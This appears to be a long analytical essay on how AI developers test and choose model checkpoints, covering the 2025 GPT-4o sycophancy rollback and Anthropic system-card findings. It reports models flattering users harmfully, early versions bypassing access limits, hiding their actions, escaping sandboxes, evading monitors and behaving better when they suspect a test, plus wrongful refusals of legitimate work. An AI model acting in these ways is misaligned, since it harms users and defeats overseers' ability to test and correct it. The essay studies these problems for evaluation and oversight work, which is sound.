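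This takes five or six training runs on average. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, misaligned models will learn to pass. Passing is then almost no evidence that a model is aligned, and the chance stays near 10%.

Picking one of $k$ candidates applies little pressure because it conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, or 3.3 bits for ten candidates. It also cannot make any trait more than $k$ times as likely as in a random candidate. If one run in 1,000 produces a model skilled at hiding misbehavior, a pool of ten contains such a model at most 1% of the time, so the risk of choosing one is at most 1%. Training, by contrast, could make the trait common. Even at one bit per scored answer, the limit for one of Llama 2's reinforcement learning runs would be more than 100,000 bits.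 Real training uses far less than that limit, but still vastly more than a single choice does.

The essay's 50% figure depends on its assumptions. If the base rate is 1% and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Ideas from the same research community may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that either 20% of the ideas work or none do. The base rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned half the time. But if ten models fail before one passes, the chance that it is aligned is only about 19%, because the failures suggest that none of the ideas work.

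*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, makes this point about related attempts and rejects any general rule. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training on a test can therefore be worthwhile even if it weakens the test. If training made the test useless but raised the base rate of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with the essay's 50%. The reply suggests this is most likely early in training, when a model's values can still change but the model cannot yet fool the test. Nobody knows these rates for real models, so the argument can help developers reason about the decision but can't settle it. The bit count is more reliable, but only for a single choice among existing candidates.

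### When repeated selection becomes training

If a model fails a test, developers usually adjust the data or the reward, retrain and test again. Over ten rounds of choosing among ten candidates, with each round starting from the previous winner, they can learn up to 33 bits about the test, as much as from one choice among ten billion. A team that also reads which of 500 questions a model failed could learn up to 500 bits in a single round, and if the team writes training examples to fix those failures, it is close to training on the test.

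Any monitoring tool has a similar problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that using a monitor to find and fix problems favors the kinds of misbehavior it misses. Keeping test questions secret doesn't fully prevent this, because every reported score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

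An experiment from August 2026 gives some evidence that repeated optimization against safety tests can still produce real improvements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its other abilities. The benchmarks covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, to audits based on longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. We would not expect the gains to carry over so widely if the agents had merely learned the quirks of the original tests.

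Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that the failures it studied were narrower than those in real products, that its audits are also only proxies, and that it did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment also did not compare training on a test with using the test to choose among finished models. That comparison would need a trusted measure of alignment that neither method used, like Gao and colleagues' gold reward.

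Testing only the finished model can miss problems even if the model doesn't recognize the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a released checkpoint may show no visible trace of behavior that evaluators could have detected partway through training. It recommends also searching the answers a model produces during training for signs of trouble. Earlier checkpoints can therefore be worth keeping even if nobody would release them, because they may help explain how the final one developed.

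## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. The new version had done well on OpenAI's benchmarks and in trials with users, but some staff who tested it by hand had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to release it in unusual detail, and employees later gave The New York Times a fuller account that was less favorable to the company.

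### What OpenAI changed

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model for launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have added to the model's sycophancy when combined with the others.

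One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape the finished model. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point more than a flattering one, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6 points, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy flatters 0.2% of the time after one change, 12% after two and 88% after all three. Tests of each change alone would therefore find almost no flattery. OpenAI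 doesn't give its reward weights or β, so we can't tell how closely the real update followed this pattern.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was easy to overoptimize. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A thumbs-up always comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so a user who shares a business plan also rates the model's assessment of it.

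### What the checks showed

OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced model designers talk to the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off; some were concerned about tone and style |
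| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
| Small A/B tests | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Only the safety tests could routinely block a launch. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly used those results to track overall progress.

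The A/B test was also less independent of training than it looked, because its measures included thumbs ratings and the update had been trained partly on those ratings. We would expect such a model to get more thumbs-up ratings whether or not it had become more useful. Meta had a similar problem when it compared Llama 2 variants using reward models that had also selected the answers those variants were trained on.

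### Release and rollback

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

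ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their reports. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The model replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

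### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes a choice among many candidates, whereas OpenAI's account follows a single candidate through its checks. Engineers made versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

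HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway. *The Decoder*'s summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, describes the team as warning against the release, a stronger claim than Hill and Valentino-DeVries make.

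The two accounts conflict most clearly over what the testers noticed. OpenAI says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of a formal test result, but then the formal results left out the testers' most useful finding.

The accounts also differ on how much user retention mattered. OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" as one of several A/B measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important yardstick by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Lambert had argued in May that the release was an error rather than a deliberate attempt to hook users, because the people who train model behavior at AI companies told him they weren't thinking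 about retention. That may be true of the trainers, but the choice of HH also depended on measures that the product team cared about.

Training had already produced the sycophancy before the A/B test could select for it. If the other finalists flattered users less, choosing by return rate favored the most sycophantic one. Neither account describes how the other finalists behaved.

OpenAI described the restored model as having more balanced responses. Employees knew this model, released in late March, as GG. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI therefore chose among saved models a second time, and accepted some flattery to keep GG's better technical skills.

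### Should testers be able to block a release?

The developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the hands-on testers. OpenAI largely agrees. The facts partly support this view, since the testers raised their doubts before the launch and were right, and waiting would have done little harm because ChatGPT already had a working model. Lambert explains that the company went ahead anyway because researchers are used to improving measurable scores, models often seem odd, and it is hard to say what is wrong with one that does.

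If the testers had blocked HH, however, ChatGPT would still have been too agreeable. Users would have avoided a few days of HH but kept GG, the model they got back after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, which they describe as an echo chamber for some users throughout that spring and summer. They don't trace each case to a particular version. Neither account mentions whether the Model Behavior team had objected to GG a month earlier. If the team hadn't, testers may be better at noticing a sudden change than a gradual one.

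Doubts elsewhere in the company also faced a high standard of proof. A study with MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Safety researchers then suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some staff considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the same investigation.

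### Would a better test have been enough?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so didn't know the model was violating the company's own goals. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public collections of such tests. A sycophancy score would have given the testers a number to weigh against the A/B results.

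But a sycophancy score would have blocked the release only if OpenAI had decided which scores were unacceptable. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception that did not normally stop a launch, and it could have treated a sycophancy test the same way. The test would also have had to cover the right behaviors. Besides flattering users, HH validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A test of whether a model changes its answer to match a user's opinion could miss those last three behaviors.

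Better metrics would probably have helped here, because the Model Spec had already named the fault. They seem less likely to be enough in general. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, asks whether every new kind of feedback will force developers to search the model's whole behavior again for new problems. Developers can't write a test for a fault they haven't thought of, but a person talking to the model may notice it.

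### Do testers' impressions just reflect taste?

Hullman is also unconvinced by the testers' judgments, because people's sense of how a chatbot should behave varies from person to person, shifts as they learn what it can do, and may be a poor guide to how risky an update is. Hullman adds that the failure looks more obvious in hindsight than it would have beforehand.

The blogger Sean Goedecke goes further, arguing that people attacked the update because its flattery was clumsy, at least to jaded engineers who know AI well, and not because users dislike flattery. Some evidence supports this. The A/B testers liked HH, and the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users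 loved too much*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but most users no longer had that choice.

The testers were applying more than personal taste. OpenAI says they know the Model Spec thoroughly, though it admits that their work involves "judgment and taste". A user may enjoy being praised for stopping medication, but that doesn't show the praise was good for them. An A/B test that lasts days or weeks measures the enjoyment and misses most of the consequences.

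The complaint that testers are few and their impressions unrecorded is harder to assess, because OpenAI does not say how many people tested HH, how many had doubts or what they wrote down. If the Slack channel existed, the company has some record. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on sycophancy and user retention. Part of any such record may therefore eventually become public.

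OpenAI could have tested the impression before launch by measuring it. Suppose staff had read 400 answers each from GG and HH, without knowing which was which, and counted those with excessive praise. If GG's true rate was 10% and HH's was 20%, the expected gap would be about four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. Someone would still have had to define excessive praise, but others could then have examined and disputed the definition.

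### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would formally approve a model's behavior before every launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

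Georgetown Law noted at the end of July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It was still unknown who had approved the April release or what scores an update needed to pass.

A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included results from a sycophancy test. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned what that scoring method rewards. The drop in real conversations is more reassuring, but it also depends on how OpenAI defines sycophancy. The card gives no score for HH, so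 we don't know whether this test would have caught it.

In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. But the commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

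In August 2026, OpenAI released another model whose live results conflicted with other evidence. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers new default models for ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy but reports tests with long simulated conversations. On self-harm, the share of messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations tripled. OpenAI had deliberately made the test difficult, and it called the decline statistically significant. It released the model because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. These live experiments were better evidence than the A/B tests of HH because they measured harmful answers rather than whether users liked the model, but they could still miss failures that are rare in ordinary use. Outsiders know about this conflict because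 OpenAI published both results. They would find it much harder to check whether hands-on testers had doubts, or whether anyone formally approved the model's behavior.

### How often do testers' doubts prove right?

We can't tell from this case how reliable testers' doubts are. We know about these doubts because the release failed in public. If testers had similar doubts about an update that users went on to enjoy, people outside the company would have had little reason to ask about them. Even without that bias, one correct warning is weak evidence. If only one warning in five were right, there would still be a 20% chance that the first one we heard about was right.

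Whether testers should have a veto depends heavily on how often they raise false alarms. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers voice doubts about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also doubt 5% of sound updates, an update they doubt has a 46% chance of a serious fault. If they doubt 30% of sound updates, the chance is only 12%, and a veto would delay about seven sound updates for every faulty one it stopped. That might still be worthwhile if most delays lasted a few days and ended with someone learning what the testers had noticed.

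OpenAI could begin to estimate these rates by recording each tester's verdict before the A/B results arrive and comparing it with what happens after launch. GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year, so this would take a long time unless testers also judged the finalists that weren't chosen. When a tester's doubts stopped a release, OpenAI would not learn how that model would have behaved with hundreds of millions of users.

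## What system cards of 2025 and 2026 disclose about checkpoints

OpenAI did not explain how it came to release HH until after withdrawing it. A system card normally comes out with the model, so the developer can describe earlier versions before anything has gone wrong in public. Anthropic's cards discuss earlier checkpoints directly.

### Many checkpoints tested, one described

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests of several safety-trained checkpoints, several "helpful-only" checkpoints without safety training, and the final release candidates. Some checkpoints did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same practice and pattern.

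To judge how dangerous a model might be, Anthropic counted every checkpoint's scores, including the highest. Because of the winner's curse, this assessment errs toward caution. If five checkpoints are equally capable and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. The resulting profile combines scores from different checkpoints, and perhaps no single checkpoint matches it.

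Most other results describe only the released version. Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 98.96% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. It wrongly refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in harmless answers to Opus 4's greater skill in biology. Without both figures for the other checkpoints, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic chose this balance between harmlessness and wrongful refusals or training happened to end there.

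Specialists tested Anthropic's Opus 4 throughout fine-tuning, and the training team used their findings to improve later versions. In the best-known case, early checkpoints were too ready to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised against deploying the early version it had examined. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent the model from following such instructions, and after further training it judged the problem largely solved.

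Anthropic released Opus 4.6 even though it was worse than its predecessor in some respects. It was better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, and it sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking first. Anthropic concluded that neither problem was serious enough to affect the release, and it published this judgment about acceptable behavior, so readers can disagree with it.

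### Claude Mythos Preview's earlier versions

The most detailed account concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could previously use a new checkpoint as soon as it did well enough on tests run during training. Mythos Preview seemed so capable that the company first held it back for 24 hours. A team from several departments ran about a dozen quick assessments and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders then approved wider use, and staff got the first version on February 24.

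Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Early versions of the model got around access restrictions to finish a task, exposed internal material or disrupted other people's work, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved versions before the final one. Anthropic adjusted the training at several points in response. It considers the final version greatly improved, though still prone to reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

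The 24-hour check missed the worst behavior. Anthropic explains that this behavior was rare and emerged in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate with its automated auditor, a model that generates test scenarios. Only a small group had access during the check, so they tried fewer kinds of task than the whole staff later did. The short deadline also made them focus on the most blatant failures. Ordinary use later revealed the behavior, much as Meta's staff noticed that Llama 2 had become worse at rhyming.

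Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts from earlier versions and none from the final one. This does not by itself show that the final version is better. If the true rate were one in a million, it would take about three million transcripts without a cover-up to provide strong evidence of improvement. The number of incidents also depends on how long staff used each version and what they used it for.

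Anthropic's main behavioral test covers more situations. An investigator model conducts 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scores them on several dozen measures. By these scores, misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6. However, some scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an earlier Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic points out that a new model that behaved just as badly, but in different situations, would look better than it is, though the company doubts that this made much difference here.

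A lower rate of misbehavior may not mean lower risk. On every test of what a model is inclined to do, all the versions of Mythos Preview that staff used looked safer than Opus 4.6. Anthropic still thinks Mythos Preview probably poses more alignment risk than any model it had released before, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and more access. Developers who compare candidates by their rate of misbehavior would choose one that misbehaves half as often as another but does three times as much damage each time, even though it causes 50% more harm overall.

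### More training, or a choice between candidates?

In Anthropic's account of these incidents, the company found a problem, changed its training method and trained another version of the model. The account doesn't describe comparing two finished candidates and choosing the one whose faults were easier to accept.

Repeated retraining can adapt a model to the tests themselves. To guard against this, Anthropic did not reuse tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training in its alignment assessments, except in its review of behavior during training. Many of the assessments also covered behavior that it had not directly trained for. The improvement is therefore more likely to be real, but the tests were not entirely independent, because Anthropic ran them throughout post-training and could act on the results.

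Anthropic separately decided to limit access to the model because of its hacking skills. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this.

Staff complained that earlier versions wrote dense, jargon-filled technical prose and sometimes refused legitimate research tasks. Both problems had largely improved by the final version. For the first time, Anthropic also included a section of "impressions", which is close to a published vibe test. It gives examples of the model's writing and conversation because formal tests often miss subtler traits of a model's character. But staff picked examples they found striking or amusing, so readers can't tell how typical the examples are. Similar examples from a rejected checkpoint would reveal more about the choice of checkpoint.

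### When outsiders test a different version

Thorough testing takes time, so outside testers often have to start before the final version exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested pre-release checkpoints of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for willingness to sabotage safety research. Andon Labs, a private testing company, ran earlier versions of Mythos Preview in a competitive simulation where the only instruction was to pursue a goal. These versions acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6. Anthropic used an earlier version for its slowest biology tests and relied on automated scores to show that the final model was about equally capable.

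Versions of a model can differ enough to mislead the public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, and some people who saw those results concluded, correctly for that checkpoint, that Anthropic was exaggerating.

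UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the checkpoint completed one simulated attack on a computer network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second in 3 of 10. No other model had completed the second in 10 attempts. The result on the second attack is weak evidence by itself of a difference between two versions. If they were equally good and 3 of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to the newer version about one time in ten. Epoch AI's index, which covers many more tasks, makes luck a much less likely explanation.

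By contrast, the early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR received was better at AI research and development than the model released in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. If a stronger version can't complete a dangerous task, the weaker release probably can't either, but a success doesn't show whether the release could do it. When testers have a weaker version, as with the early Mythos Preview results, they can learn much about the release only if that version succeeds.

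This reasoning works for skills, where one version can be stronger in every respect, but not for behavior, because later training can fix one fault and introduce another. Results from an early checkpoint therefore don't show whether the final one is honest. Apollo Research's advice on the early Opus 4 was sound for the version it tested, but someone had to repeat the tests on the release candidate to know whether the advice still applied.

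Outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them which version is stronger. They could check the developer's claim by rerunning a small, random part of their tests on the released model. It would also help if every published score were labeled with its checkpoint.

### Models that recognize tests

Developers who compare candidate checkpoints assume that the models behave in tests roughly as they would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, weakens that assumption. It distorts comparisons most when candidates differ in how often they recognize tests.

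Suppose candidate A misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and candidate B in 4%. A recognizes 20% of tests and B recognizes 80%, and both always behave well when they recognize a test. In testing, A misbehaves 1.6% of the time and B only 0.8%. A developer choosing by test results would pick B, even though it misbehaves twice as often in real tasks. Over many rounds, choosing this way favors models that are good at recognizing tests.

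Evaluation awareness could especially distort comparisons between early and late checkpoints. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers removed examples showing evaluation awareness from the training data, but awareness still rose during the short training run that followed. Covert bad behavior became more common when researchers suppressed models' awareness and less common when they increased it. A later checkpoint may therefore score better partly because it has learned to recognize tests.

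The published figures on models' awareness of being tested can't be put on one trend line, because privately considering the possibility of a test, mentioning it and being convinced of it are different things. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated from the model's internal activity that it privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral test. Anthropic had not applied this method to earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports how often the model *expressed* suspicion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) recounts that it did so more often than any other recent Claude model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation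 in 96% of cases.

Still, they show how much a test might understate misbehavior. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If the scenarios are otherwise alike, its true rate of misbehavior is about 1.4 times the measured rate when it suspects 29% of them, and 25 times when it suspects 96%. Anthropic considered 29% low enough, given its other evidence, to be reasonably confident that it understood the model. That argument would be much harder to make at 96%.

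Mythos 5.2's results on a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) show the difficulty. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Test recognition alone could explain this improvement only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios and never misbehaved when it did. That is an extreme assumption because models can suspect a test and misbehave anyway, but after UK AISI's result, the high percentage alone isn't a reason to dismiss it. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion makes its behavior in real use harder to predict, and also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts from internal use, outside tests and studies of the model's internal workings.

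Outside reviewers share the concern. METR named evaluation awareness as its main worry about the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, according to the 2026 essay *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

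Developers have two main ways to deal with models that suspect they are being tested. They can suppress the internal signals associated with that suspicion and see whether the model behaves differently, as Anthropic did during its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview. Or they can make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models, including a pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated work at an AI company. The models could tell these tests from real use only slightly better than chance. This is encouraging, but newer models may be harder to fool, and keeping thousands of scenarios realistic takes a lot of work.

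### Replaying real conversations

Past user conversations can serve as realistic tests of a new model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a paper on running them through an unreleased model to forecast its behavior after launch. OpenAI reported that 92% of the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change, up or down.

This could be very useful for comparing candidates, because a developer could run the same conversations through each one. The models would also be less likely to detect a test, since real users wrote the messages. Such a comparison of GG and HH in April 2025 might have shown which flattered users more, if someone had measured flattery.

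However, a forecast that gets the direction right doesn't show how large the change will be. A fault that becomes 1% more common and one that triples both count as increases. If the same accuracy held for 25 behaviors, we would expect two forecasts to get the direction wrong, and one of those might be for the behavior that matters most. Very rare faults may not appear in the sample at all.

Replay also can't fully show how a conversation with the new model would develop, because the user's messages were replies to the old one. Anthropic's 2022 assistant study had a similar problem because it scored single replies at the end of other models' conversations. A model that gradually encourages a user's delusions might look fine when it writes only one reply.

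### Who approves a release

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which level of safeguards Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 required. For Opus 4, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, also oversaw the process. Under the version of the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, subject experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk.

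Anthropic says its most concrete tests no longer challenge its best models, so it relies more on trends and on staff reports, which it calls inherently subjective. Mowshowitz describes the company's risk decisions as ultimately a matter of "vibes", but thinks most of them turn out well.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to company leaders, and a board committee provided oversight. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further requirement that a model pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

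Reviewing staff use separately makes sense, since the incidents with Mythos Preview happened before release. Staff can also use a model that is never released, and that model can still help shape its successors. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and identified three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

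Most of these procedures concern severe harm. Two candidates could be equally safe by that standard even if one flatters users and the other lectures them. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behavior before launch. This promise covers such differences in principle, but even if OpenAI named the approvers, outsiders would not know which alternatives they saw. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that UK AISI tests models and shares its findings with developers, but has no power to approve or ban models.

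### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to publish how they chose a checkpoint. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes fairly close, but a developer could comply without mentioning any checkpoints it rejected. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

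New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Readers will again learn little from these disclosures about why one version was better than another.

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure, but mostly to regulators rather than the public. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers key design choices and the reasons for them, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Choosing a checkpoint could plausibly count as a key design choice, but users still wouldn't see the explanation. Providers of many open models are exempt unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk.

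### How developers compare

OpenAI and Anthropic tend to disclose different information about checkpoints. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes the conflicting evidence, so readers can assess the reasoning behind that release, but journalists revealed that HH had been one of several finalists. Anthropic says more about what went wrong in earlier versions and how it responded, but it doesn't describe rival finalists either.

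Readers can infer from the averaging mentioned in Google's Gemma reports that there were several candidates, but not how their behavior differed or how averaging affected their tone.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't by itself explain why a developer chose a checkpoint. Meta released Llama 3's weights but didn't define what made its chosen checkpoints "best performing." The Allen Institute explained that it preferred a more concise chat model, and skeptics can test the models it released from each training stage. The institute can be this open partly because its models are less dangerous than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose early checkpoints would be risky to publish. Anthropic could still publish refusal rates, flattery scores and sample answers for two or three finalists without releasing weights.
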